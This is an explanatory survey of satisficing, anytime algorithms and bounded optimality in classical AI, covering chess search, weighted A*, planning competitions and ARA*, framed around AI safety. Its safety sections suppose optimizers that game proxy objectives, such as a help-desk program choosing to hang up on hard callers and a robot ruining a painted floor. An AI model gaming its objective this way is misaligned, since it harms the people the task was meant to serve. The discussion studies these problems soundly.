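# Satisficing, Anytime Planning and Bounded Optimality: What Classical AI Learned About Good-Enough Solutions, and What It Means for Safety

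## What were satisficing, anytime planning and bounded optimality meant to solve?

Satisficing, anytime planning and bounded optimality are methods for making decisions when there is too little time, information or computing power to find the best option. Economists and AI researchers developed these ideas between the 1940s and the mid-1990s, using "agent" to mean anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. A satisficing agent takes the first option it finds that meets a preset standard. An anytime planner keeps improving its plan and can return its current plan at any time. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that scores best of all the programs its machine can run.

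The inventors of these methods wanted to save computation. AI safety researchers later took an interest in them for a reason the inventors did not have. They hoped that an agent that does not push for the maximum would do less damage if someone gave it the wrong goal.

### Expected utility and the maximizer

The usual standard of rational choice in economics and philosophy is expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. The expected utility of an act *A* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

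EU(*A*) = Σ P_A(*o*) · U(*o*)

The sum runs over the outcomes *o*, P_A(*o*) is the probability of *o* if the agent does *A*, and U(*o*) is the utility of *o*. A maximizer is an agent that always picks the option it estimates to have the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, walking dry without it is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a maximizer takes it. If the three outcomes are instead worth 4, 8 and 2, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the maximizer leaves it. Anyone who specifies a maximizer's utilities therefore has to get the distances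 between outcomes right as well as their order.

The case for maximizing rests partly on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lists three conditions for the theorem: the agent can rank any two gambles, and its rankings never form a cycle; it regards no gamble as infinitely better than another; and mixing two gambles with the same third one never reverses their order. If an agent meets these conditions, its preferences match the expected values of some utility function.

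This requires the agent to calculate, but not to know everything, since the probabilities are its own. Russell and Subramanian concluded in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that no perfectly rational agent exists in any nontrivial environment, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time.

### Why the best option is usually out of reach

Computer scientists treat finding the best action as a search problem. A program generates options, works out where each one leads, scores the results and keeps the option with the highest score. It can check every option when there are only a few, but in most real problems each further step multiplies the number of possibilities, and checking them all soon becomes infeasible.

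Chess is the standard example, and the standard figures come from Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). In principle, a machine could play perfectly by following every move and every reply to the end of the game and then working backward. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 continuations, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, and one a trillion times faster would still need 10⁷⁸ years. Storing the right move for every position in advance is also impractical, because there are around 10⁴³ positions.

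Shannon settled for a machine that would play a "tolerably good" game. It would look a few moves ahead, assume that the opponent makes the strongest reply, and score the resulting positions by a rough formula that gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for mobility and weak pawns. The formula is quick to compute, but it is only a proxy for winning and can mislead. Halfway through an exchange of queens, it counts White as a queen ahead even though Black is about to recapture. Shannon's remedy was to follow such exchanges until the position became quiet, and only then score it.

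### Simon's alternative

Herbert Simon, a political scientist who became one of the founders of AI, met the same difficulty among city officials. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the idea to a 1934–5 study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. Their heads seemed to agree on the programme's purpose but quarrelled continually over how much to spend on upkeep and how much on supervising play. According to Simon's economics books, they should have moved money from one to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. The officials did not do this "because, intellectually, they couldn't". Nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either use. Each official instead fell back on a goal he could see, green space for one and children playing under adult guidance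 for the other.

*Administrative Behavior* (1947), the book that grew out of Simon's doctoral thesis, made such limits the centre of a theory of organizations. A classical decision maker must know every alternative, foresee the results of each, be sure how much each result will matter, and compare all the results on one scale. Simon argued that real administrators can do none of this fully. Simon later said, though, that the book described limited rationality mostly as a shortfall from omniscience. It did not yet explain how a limited agent could choose.

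Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a 1953 draft for the RAND Corporation, proposed a model of choice for organisms with limited computational ability. The paper published under the same title in 1955 replaced the fine scale of utilities with a coarse one on which an outcome is either satisfactory or not. The dividing line is the aspiration level, the standard an option must meet before the agent accepts it.

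Simon's running example is the sale of a house. The seller sets an acceptance price, say $15,000, and sells as soon as an offer reaches it. This rule treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, though a rational seller would prefer $25,000. Simon defended the rule by noting that offers often arrive one after another, so the seller must answer the first before seeing the second. He added that where extra money brings less and less benefit, dividing prices into only satisfactory and unsatisfactory may be a fair approximation to a finer scale.

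An appendix derives the best acceptance price for each day, which equals the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing today and setting every later price optimally. Calculating this price requires almost complete information about future offers. A seller without that information starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, "without ever making probability calculations".

Simon tried a similar procedure on two middle-game chess positions, looking for any move that led to a clearly won position rather than the best move. Eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but he needed to examine fewer than 100. This rough trial measured how much the procedure reduced the search, but not how strong the moves were.

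Simon used the word "satisfice" in 1956, in "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment", but not in his 1955 paper. In the 1956 paper, he argued that organisms can manage with simple choice mechanisms partly because their environments allow it. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, date the idea to 1955 and define it much as Simon did, as a search for an alternative that meets an aspiration level, without optimizing.

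Economists soon had a rival interpretation of satisficing. In George Stigler's 1961 account of search, a person keeps looking until the cost of another look equals its expected gain. On that view, a satisficer is a maximizer who accounts for search costs. Simon, who wrote that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize", objected that the calculation requires estimates of cost and gain in a situation already too complicated to calculate. He allowed, however, that aspiration levels that rise in easy conditions and fall in hard ones might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as optimizing with search costs included.

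Simon thought a planner could also save effort by finding the exact optimum of a simplified problem, rather than setting a low standard for the original one. He and three colleagues did this for factories with fluctuating orders. By assuming that all costs follow quadratic curves, they obtained a simple linear rule for setting production. Although the rule is optimal for the simplified problem, it is at best satisfactory in a real factory.

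### From satisficing to bounded optimality

Most of the later steps came from AI, and Russell and Subramanian recount many of them:

- 1957: Simon coined "bounded rationality" for the study of choice within the reach of real agents.
- 1971: The statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary maximizing, or "type I" rationality, from a "type II" that also counts the cost of deliberating.
- 1987: Horvitz, in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, proposed weighing the benefit of more computation against the cost of acting on a partial result.
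- 1988: Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy described anytime algorithms, which a user can interrupt at any moment and whose answers tend to improve with time.
- 1989: A symposium on AI and limited rationality gathered work on metareasoning, that is, reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop.
- 1991: Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined bounded optimality as a property of an agent's program, given the machine that runs it.
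- 1995: Russell and Subramanian made the definition formal and constructed agents that provably satisfy it, for a simple class of machines.

This work was meant to address the problem that finding the best action can take too long. Russell and Subramanian mention a chess program that is certain to find the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They also had a practical objection to satisficing, which described how various real agents behave but had not become a general method for designing good ones. If computation were free and instant, Good's type II agent and a bounded-optimal agent would both be ordinary maximizers. The aim in this literature is to get as close to the maximum as the computational budget allows.

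### When the objective is wrong

The safety worry starts from the opposite case, an agent with plenty of computing power and a faulty goal. Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they give a system a proxy objective, a measurable goal that only approximates what they want. For example, a telephone help desk might rate its staff by calls closed per hour. At first, staff stop dawdling and callers get help sooner. If the manager presses for higher scores, staff learn to rush. Eventually, the surest way to a high score is to hang up on anyone with a difficult problem, so the count of closed calls keeps rising while the service gets worse. Pushing a proxy objective so far that the true goal suffers is called over-optimization, or Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

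Optimizing a proxy hard is dangerous for two reasons. First, the proxy and the true goal may agree well enough over the range of ordinary behavior, but a search for extreme scores leads outside that range. Second, a maximizer gives no weight to anything the designers left out of the objective, so it will give up any amount of it for a slightly higher score. Simon remarked in 1955 that the classical scheme has no room for "unanticipated consequences", meaning that real people cannot foresee enough to use it. The safety concern is an agent that can use the scheme but works from a list of consequences that someone else left incomplete.

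Shannon's piece count is also a proxy, but its error in the queen exchange is easy to fix by searching one move further, which reveals the recapture. More search brings the chess program closer to what its designer wanted, whereas at the help desk it finds more ways to close calls without helping anyone. A method that reduces search therefore has quite different merits in the two cases.

"Not optimizing" can mean at least three things. Suppose a program chooses the rules that the help desk's staff follow, and scores each set of rules by calls closed per hour. Its owner might limit how much it computes, so that it examines fifty sets of rules and picks the highest scorer. If "hang up after two minutes" is among the fifty, the program may well choose it. Or the owner might limit the level it aims for, so that it accepts the first set of rules that reaches twelve calls an hour. Hanging up also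 reaches that level, so whether the program chooses it depends on which rules it examines first. Simon found the same difficulty in predicting chess moves. He had no theory of the order in which a player considers moves, so he could not say which satisfactory move the player would choose.

The owner might instead limit how far the program departs from trusted behavior by letting it choose only among rules that good managers already use. If the managers really are good, this rules out hanging up, no matter how long the program searches. It also rules out any improvement that nobody has tried.

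Simon's satisficer limits both its computation and the level it aims for, because it stops searching once it reaches its aspiration level. These limits can also occur separately, since a powerful computer can work for a year on a modest target and a weak one can search for the highest score it is able to find. Faster hardware loosens a limit on computation but doesn't change a target or a list of trusted actions. Evidence that one of these limits makes an agent safer is therefore not evidence that the others do, so judging any proposal for a safer, non-optimizing agent requires asking which of them it imposes.

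## How does a search program decide that a solution is good enough?

A search program needs a test for whether a solution is acceptable, and the simplest test is pass or fail. A theorem prover, for example, accepts any valid proof, however long. It stops at the first one it finds, so the only remaining choice is the order in which to search. Simon had no theory of that order when he studied chess in the 1950s, but two decades later he helped work out the best order.

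### Choosing where to look first

Simon and the statistician Joseph Kadane published their answer in 1975, in a paper on "all-or-none" solutions. Geiger and Barnett retell its main example in *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches* (1991). Treasure chests are buried at some of several sites. The digger knows the chance of finding a chest at each site and the cost of digging there, and wants to find any one chest at the lowest average cost. The best policy is to dig the sites in decreasing order of success probability divided by cost.

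Suppose site A has a 0.5 probability of holding a chest and costs 10 to dig, while site B has a probability of 0.2 and costs 2. A is more likely to hold a chest, but B has the higher ratio of probability to cost, at 0.1 compared with 0.05. A digger who starts with B pays 2 and has a 0.8 chance of having to pay another 10, for an average cost of 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10. Starting with A costs an average of 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11. The order affects only the average cost, because the chance of finding a chest is 0.6 either way.

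The general proof compares the same two sums. If the sites have probabilities p_A and p_B and costs c_A and c_B, the average costs are:

A first: c_A + (1 − p_A) · c_B

B first: c_B + (1 − p_B) · c_A

Subtracting one from the other shows that B should go first exactly when p_B/c_B is larger than p_A/c_A. The same comparison holds for any two neighbors in a longer list, so swapping two neighbors that are in the wrong order reduces the expected search effort.

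The rule needs a change when the digger has to remove one layer of earth to reach the next, because a poor layer may lie on top of a rich one. Geiger and Barnett give an example with eight layers at three sites. The layer with the lowest ratio costs 10 and has a 0.1 chance of success, but the layer directly under it costs 1 and has a 0.8 chance. As a single job, the two cost 10.8 on average and succeed with probability 0.74, allowing for the chance that the first layer is a dead end. That is a ratio of about 0.07, while neither of the other two sites has a top layer with a ratio above 0.025, so the optimal plan starts with the layer that has the lowest ratio.

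Kadane and Simon proved in *Optimal Detection Search* (1975) that this approach works under any fixed constraints on the order. The searcher finds the block of searches with the best ratio among those it could start with, carries it out, and repeats the process on the rest. But finding the best block can itself be hard. Orponen and Greiner (1990) report that finding the best order is NP-hard when the constraints form a general network rather than a tree. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size. A program that will accept any solution may therefore still not have time to work out the most efficient way to find one.

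### Setting the standard

When acceptable solutions differ in quality, the program also needs an aspiration level. In *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter of a textbook on optimal stopping, Thomas Ferguson calculates the best level for a simple version of Simon's house sale. Offers are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each costs *c* to obtain. After every refusal the seller faces the same problem as before, so the best aspiration level, *R*, never changes.

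At that level, the seller gains nothing on average by paying for another look. A new offer *x* is an improvement only if it exceeds *R*, and the improvement is then *x* − *R*. Averaged over all possible offers, including those that bring no improvement, the gain is:

∫ from R to 1 of (x − R) dx = (1 − R)²/2

Setting this equal to the cost *c* gives:

R = 1 − √(2c)

The formula holds for costs up to 0.5. If each look costs 0.02, the seller should accept any offer of at least 0.8. One offer in five is that good, so the search takes five looks on average, and the accepted offer averages 0.9. If each look costs 0.0002, the threshold rises to 0.98 and the search takes 50 looks on average. The threshold approaches the maximum of 1 as the cost of looking falls, so an agent that sets its threshold this way becomes more demanding when its hardware improves.

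The same level remains optimal if the seller can go back to an earlier offer. *Search and Satisficing* (Dean, 2017), a lecture for economics students, showed that the level also does not depend on how many options there are. A car buyer should apply the same standard in a lot of 1,000 cars as in a lot of ten. This result assumes that the buyer knows how quality varies from car to car and learns nothing more about it during the search.

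Dean also reports an experiment that compared people with this theory. Participants chose among sums written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", where each option was worth the value of its sum. They could change their selection at any time, and the computer recorded their choice at a random moment, so they had a reason to keep the best sum they had found selected. With ten options, the participants' estimated aspiration level was 9.54 for sums with three operations and 6.36 for sums with seven. The theory predicts this drop, since longer sums take more effort to check. But with 40 options, the level for the shorter sums rose to 15.54, where the theory predicts no change. The participants behaved roughly like satisficers, but they did not set the optimal aspiration level.

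Weitzman's economics paper *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) uses one number, the reservation price, to determine both where to look next and when to stop. The options can differ in cost, delay and possible rewards. An option's reservation price is the guaranteed reward that, if already in hand, would make the searcher indifferent about examining that option. The searcher examines the option with the highest reservation price first, and stops once the best reward in hand exceeds the reservation prices of all the unexamined options. If every success is worth the same amount *v* and there is no delay, an option with cost c and probability of success p has a reservation price of *v* − c/p. Ranking options by this price gives the same order as ranking them by p/c, so Simon and Kadane's rule is a special case of Weitzman's.

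Weitzman's main example shows that a good search need not be cautious. A firm can develop either of two technologies. Alpha costs 15 and, after one period, yields savings of 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and, after two periods, yields 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the firm should start with omega, because the expected value is 56.3, compared with 55.9 if it starts with alpha. If omega succeeds, the firm saves the cost of alpha, and if omega fails, the firm can still develop alpha.

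All these calculations assume that a program learns what an option is worth by examining it once. Often it has to try an option many times, as with a row of slot machines that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) analyzes a program that always plays the machine with the highest value of *n*(*E* − *R*), where *n* is the number of times that machine has been played, *E* is its average payout and *R* is the aspiration level. For example, one machine might average 0.4 after seven plays and another 0.6 after two. If *R* is 0.7, both fall short, with scores of −2.1 and −0.2, and the program plays the less familiar machine. If *R* is 0.3, both are good enough, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6, and the program plays the more familiar machine even though its average is lower.

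Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that if any machine is above the level, the program eventually settles on one that is. They also pointed out that if the level lies between the best machine and the second best, satisficing becomes optimizing, because only the best machine can pass. How far a satisficer stops short of optimizing therefore depends on where its level lies among the available options.

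### Accepting a path that is not the shortest

A route-finding program can add up the cost of any route it finds, but the cheapest route's cost isn't known in advance, so the program's designer can't specify which total is close enough. Search researchers instead express the standard as a ratio, such as "at most twice the cost of the cheapest route".

Their usual method is a variant of A*, an algorithm that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. A* keeps a list of places that it has reached but not yet explored beyond. It gives each place *n* a score:

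f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

A* gives each place *n* the score g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the cost of the best path found so far from the start to *n*, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from *n* to the goal. It always continues from the place with the lowest score. If *h* never overestimates, as with straight-line distance on a road map, the first route that A* completes has the lowest possible cost. But this guarantee requires A* to explore every place that might still lead to a lower-cost route.

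Weighted A*, which Ira Pohl introduced in 1970, multiplies the estimate by a weight *W* greater than 1:

f_W(n) = g(n) + W · h(n)

Suppose a driver can go through town A, 8 km from the start and 5 km from the goal, or through town B, 3 km from the start and 9 km from the goal, and the program's estimates are exact. A* gives the towns scores of 13 and 12 and returns the 12 km route through B. With *W* = 2, the scores are 18 and 21, so the program returns the 13 km route through A. The weight improves the scores of places near the goal relative to others, so the program continues toward the goal instead of going back to compare alternatives. *Anytime Heuristic Search* (Hansen and Zhou, 2011) says that the method can often find a nearly optimal solution in a small fraction of the time it takes to find an optimal one.

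The weight also limits how bad the answer can be. Let C* be the cost of a cheapest route and h*(n) the true cost from *n* to the goal. Until the program finishes, its list always includes some place *n* on a cheapest route that it has reached as cheaply as possible. Since *h* does not overestimate and *W* is at least 1, the score of that place satisfies:

g(n) + W · h(n) ≤ W · (g(n) + h*(n)) = W · C*

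A complete route has nothing left to estimate, so its score is its cost. The program returns it only when no score on the list is lower, so its cost is at most *W* times the lowest possible cost.

In practice the answers are usually much better than this. Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019), in *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality*, ran weighted A* on 568 planning competition problems with six ways of estimating the remaining cost and weights from 1.2 to 16. For five of the six, the median solution was optimal at every weight, and at least three-quarters of the solutions cost less than 1.15 times the optimum. Even with a weight of 16, every solution cost less than four times the optimum. The sample leans toward easier problems because it includes only those with a known optimal cost that every version of the program solved within 30 minutes. On three other kinds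 of problem, including a sliding-tile puzzle and delivery routes, the typical solution was somewhat worse than optimal once the weight reached 2.

Researchers are still looking for faster ways to stay within such a bound. *Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026) builds on focal search, in which the program shortlists the places whose ordinary A* score is within a factor *w* of the lowest. The program can then choose among them by a separate rule, such as a guess about which will lead to the goal soonest.

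### The record in automated planning

Satisficing search has had its main practical success in automated planning. A planner is a general-purpose program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For some problems, finding a plan is easy but finding the shortest one is very hard.

The standard example is the blocks world, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, one block at a time. A simple method that always works is to put every misplaced block onto the table, then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any plan has to move it at least once, so the result is never more than twice as long as the shortest plan. But finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, as Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992.

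Researchers have compared planners at the International Planning Competition since 1998. *An Overview of the International Planning Competition* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2019) describes its main tracks. Planners in the optimal track must find a plan of minimum cost. Those in the satisficing track look for the best plan they can find, which need not be optimal, and those in the agile track try to find any plan quickly. The competition uses "satisficing" differently from Simon, because a planner that stops at its first acceptable plan does badly in the satisficing track. The agile track is closer to his meaning.

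The best-known satisficing planner is LAMA, which Richter and Westphal (2014) describe in *The LAMA Planner*. LAMA uses landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan, to help guide its search. For example, if the goal is to deliver a parcel by truck, the parcel must at some point be in the truck. LAMA first runs a "greedy" search, which explores whatever looks closest to the goal, to find a plan quickly. It then runs weighted A* repeatedly with decreasing weights, keeping the best plan so far so that it can return one if interrupted.

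LAMA won the satisficing track in 2008 by a wide margin, but Richter and Westphal found that their decision to include action costs in its estimates had not helped. In some domains, a version that ignored costs solved far more problems. Every other cost-sensitive planner in that year's competition did worse than FF, an older planner that ignored costs. Planners that looked for low-cost plans from the start often ran out of time before they found any plan.

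LAMA was still competitive 15 years later. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) reported results on seven new kinds of problem, including Rubik's Cube and quantum circuit layout. LAMA ran as a baseline and did not compete for prizes.

| Track | Score for each problem | Winner's total | Baseline's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for an optimal plan | Ragnarok, 77 | Search without any estimates, 50 |
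| Satisficing | Cost of a reference plan divided by cost of the plan found | Scorpion Maidu, 71.86 | LAMA, 68.76 |
| Agile | 1 for a plan within one second, falling to 0 at 300 seconds | DecStar, 40.25 | LAMA's first search, 40.28 |

The totals cannot be compared between tracks because each track measures something different. In the satisficing track, the joint winners, Scorpion Maidu and the closely related Levitron, earned only about half of the 140 possible points. Results also varied greatly by type of problem. Scorpion Maidu scored nothing on a set of labyrinth puzzles, while a much lower-ranked planner scored 14.14. Fišer and Pommerening asked their audience not to treat the winners as the state of the art and the rest as obsolete.

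Since 2008, each planning competition has produced a planner that beat all its predecessors, though some old programs still lead on particular problems. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) found this by running 29 planners from 1998 to 2023 on the same modern machines, with 30 minutes for each problem. It counted only the problems solved and disregarded the quality of the plans. FF, from 2000, solved 537, the 2008 version of LAMA solved 644 and its 2011 version solved 781. Levitron, from 2023, solved 953, the most of any planner.

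*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used LAMA as the reference for testing how well the large language models DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 plan. The organizers of the 2026 International Planning Competition kept the optimal, satisficing and agile tracks for problems that involve numerical quantities.

### Why a guarantee may not be worth having

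*The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 2013), written in the late 1980s, argues that the time spent finding a solution is part of how good the solution is. Its example is a general who needs a battle plan. One colonel can produce a brilliant and safe plan in three days, and another can produce a riskier one in three hours. The general would take the first plan if both were already on the desk, but the general has to choose between the colonels, and the second is the better choice if time is short. This reasoning counts against treating the optimal plan as the ideal and a satisficing plan as a compromise, as the competition does.

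They also derived a paradox about programs that guarantee the best solution when every step examined counts against that solution. Such a program has to examine the steps on the best path to find it, but if it examines only those, it can't rule out a shorter path. Examining any other steps to rule one out makes the solution worse than if the program had examined the best path alone.

The argument assumes that a program can learn about a step only by examining it. It rules out a guarantee, but not a good average result. Hansson and Mayer therefore recommended maximizing expected utility, with computing time included in the utility. This is close to Stigler's view of satisficing.

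They tested the idea on the Eight Puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame. Their solver looked a fixed number of moves ahead before each move, and a second program chose that number by predicting the solver's performance. They assumed a user who would be about equally happy with a 20-move solution after eight minutes, a 68-move solution after six or a 93-move solution after four. Across all levels of difficulty, with 1,000 puzzles at each, the program chose the best number 88.3% of the time and was off by at most one 95.4% of the time. Its worst choices lost less than 0.1% of the achievable utility. The test was easy, with a small puzzle and only one setting to choose, but it showed that a program could find a sensible trade-off between speed and quality without first finding the optimal solution.

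### What the goal test leaves out

Hansson and Mayer's general judges a battle plan by the danger to civilians as well as by whether it wins the battle. A planner considers such factors only if somebody has written them into the problem. In Richter and Westphal's formal definition, a goal specifies the final values of some features of the world and may leave the rest open. Any sequence of actions that achieves the goal is a plan, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions.

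Suppose a robot has to bring a parcel to an office, and one route crosses a freshly painted floor. If neither the goal nor the action costs account for the paint, a plan that ruins the floor is correct for both optimal and satisficing planners.

Satisficing planners succeeded on problems where the goal test was correct by definition. They relaxed the requirement that a plan have the lowest possible cost, so a plan was good enough if it reached the goal without costing too much more than necessary. They did not require the plan's effects to be mild. A costlier plan may even disturb more of the world, since it often contains more actions. In the blocks world, moving every misplaced block to the table and then building the goal stacks can take up to twice as many moves as the shortest plan.

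## How can a planner be stopped at any moment and still give a useful answer?

The planner LAMA keeps the best plan it has found so far, so that it can return that plan if someone interrupts it. This makes it an anytime algorithm, a term Dean and Boddy (1988) coined in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* while studying robots whose time to plan varies.

Their example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot must identify each object and send it to the right bin before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyzes an image, the more likely it is to identify the object correctly. But it may have less time if the belt speeds up or several objects arrive together. A program that always takes four seconds won't have an answer ready if the robot has only three, and it can't use the extra time to improve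 its answer if the robot has ten.

Dean and Boddy wanted programs that a robot could suspend and resume with almost no overhead, that would return an answer whenever they were stopped, and whose answers would improve with time in a well-behaved way. Many existing algorithms already came close, such as numerical methods that refine an approximation step by step.

Horvitz had developed much the same idea, later known as flexible computation, for medical decisions. He objected that research on algorithms treated an unfinished computation as worthless, when a partial result often has some value. He wanted extra computation to keep raising the value of the result, net of the loss from delay, over as wide a range of running times as possible. He also wanted "graceful degradation", in which a small cut in computing time causes only a small loss of value. Finally, he wanted a system to choose the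 available method with the highest net value in the time it has. He called this last property bounded optimality, a term Russell later applied to the agent's whole program rather than to its choice among methods.

### Performance profiles and shared time

A performance profile is a curve giving the expected quality of an algorithm's answer for each amount of running time. Suppose the conveyor robot picks the right bin 50% of the time after one second of analysis, 70% after two seconds, 80% after three and 85% after four. The successive gains of 50, 20, 10 and 5 percentage points show diminishing returns. An ordinary program has what Dean and Boddy called a one-shot profile, meaning that it gives no useful answer until it finishes and the answer doesn't improve afterward.

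Profiles also help a robot divide its time among several problems. Suppose two objects are in view, one that will reach the end of the belt in two seconds and another in four, and the robot can analyze only one at a time. If it splits the first two seconds equally between them and then spends the remaining two on the later object, it succeeds 50% of the time on the earlier object and 80% of the time on the later one.

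Dean and Boddy's procedure does better by working backward from the last deadline. It gives the third and fourth seconds to the later object, the only one they can help, which brings that object's success rate to 70%. It gives the first two seconds to the earlier object, where they add 50 and then 20 points, because another second on the later object would add only 10. Each object now has a 70% chance of reaching the right bin, so the robot sorts 1.4 objects correctly on average instead of 1.3.

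When extra time brings diminishing returns, the planner can give each slice of time to the problem that gains most from it. If the slices are short enough, the resulting schedule is as close to the best one as the designer likes. This procedure assumes that the robot's decisions are independent. If the robot had to fit the two objects together, the best action for one would depend on the action for the other. Dean and Boddy left that case to later work.

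### Making do without a deadline

Some programs need their running time set before they start. They use it to decide, for example, how finely to divide a problem, and they may have no answer until the time is up. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, distinguish these contract algorithms from interruptible algorithms, which a user can stop without warning. Contract algorithms are often easier to design, but interruptible ones are useful in more situations.

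In 1991, Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein described a general way to make a contract algorithm interruptible. The computer runs the algorithm with a limit of 1 second, then starts it again with a limit of 2 seconds, then 4, and so on. When the user interrupts, the computer returns the answer from the longest run it has finished.

The worst time to interrupt is just before a run ends. If the longest finished run lasted 2ᵏ seconds, the one in progress will last 2ᵏ⁺¹, and the total time when it ends will be:

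1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁺¹ = 2ᵏ⁺² − 1

This total is just under four times 2ᵏ. So at any moment after the first second, the longest finished run took more than a quarter of the time elapsed.

A user who interrupts just before 15 seconds, for example, gets the answer from a 4-second run. The computer used another 3 seconds on shorter runs and almost 8 on a run it did not finish. With a known deadline, it could have used all 15 seconds for a single run. A machine four times faster makes up the difference, because in 15 seconds it does 60 seconds' worth of the original machine's work. That is enough to finish the runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, which total 31 seconds, so the user gets the answer from a 16-second run. If longer runs never give worse answers, this is at least as good as the answer from a 15-second run on the original machine.

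Doubling is the best constant growth rate. If each run is *r* times as long as the one before, the same sum gives a worst-case ratio that approaches:

r²/(r − 1)

This is 4.5 when *r* is 1.5, 4 when *r* is 2, and 4.5 again when *r* is 3. In *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) proved that no sequence of runs on one processor can guarantee a factor below 4 if the deadline is unknown. They also showed how to choose the best sequence when the probabilities of different deadlines are known. Bernstein and colleagues extended the worst-case result to several processors running contracts in parallel, where the best possible factor falls to about 2.6 with two processors and 1.4 with ten.

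These factors measure lost time. The loss in quality depends on the profile, and is small once the curve has flattened out.

### Chess programs and robot arms

Game-playing programs use a similar method called iterative deepening, which Russell and Subramanian mention as a simple example of controlling computation in real time. The program searches one move ahead, starts over and searches two moves ahead, then three, and so on. When time runs out, it plays the best move from the deepest search it has completed.

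Starting over adds little work because each search is much larger than the last. With Shannon's figure of 30 legal moves in a typical chess position, a full search one move deeper takes about 30 times as long. Together, the earlier searches therefore add 1/30 + 1/900 + …, or about 3%, to the work of the latest one. Even if the program were given the exact deadline in advance, it could search at most one move deeper.

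Route-finding searches can overlap much more, so starting over is wasteful. *ARA\** (Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, 2003) avoids most of the repetition. Like LAMA, it repeats weighted A* with lower and lower weights, and each reduction tightens the guarantee on how far the route can be from optimal.

ARA* keeps the best path it has found to each place. If it finds a better path to a place it has already explored onward from, it puts that place on a list. The next search begins from the places on this list and those still waiting to be explored, not from the start of the route. In a small grid example, after the weight fell from 2.5 to 1.5, weighted A* explored 15 cells from scratch while ARA* explored only one. ARA* reached an optimal route after 23 explorations across all its searches, compared with 20 for a single optimal search.

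The savings were much larger on a simulated robot arm with six joints and more than 3 billion possible configurations. ARA* found its first plan in about 0.05 seconds, guaranteed to have at most three times the minimum cost, while a search for the optimal plan ran out of memory. In a slightly simpler setting, the optimal search took 5.3 minutes. ARA* took 5.5 minutes to reach the optimum, only about 4% longer, while lowering its weight from 3 to 1 in steps of 0.02, and it had a plan available almost from the start.

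Another test assigned higher costs to moving the joints near the base, which made the remaining cost harder to estimate. ARA* took 11.7 seconds to guarantee a plan within 4.5 times the minimum cost, compared with 8.8 minutes for an earlier anytime version of A* and 27.4 minutes for a series of separate weighted searches. When all movements had the same cost, however, the earlier anytime version reached the optimum first, so ARA* gives good guarantees quickly but doesn't always finish sooner.

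Likhachev and colleagues also used ARA* to plan paths for an outdoor robot, taking its speed and turning into account. In one case, ARA* found a path that cost at most 2.5 times the minimum after 0.6 seconds and a provably optimal one after 25 seconds.

### Deciding when to stop

Sometimes an outside event determines when a search must end, such as an object reaching the end of a conveyor belt. Otherwise, the system needs its own stopping rule. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, described the problem as getting a robot to act after the "right" amount of thinking.

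If the profile is reliable, the designer can set the running time in advance. Suppose we subtract 8 percentage points from the conveyor robot's score for each second of delay. Its net scores after one, two, three and four seconds are 42, 54, 56 and 53, so it should stop after three seconds.

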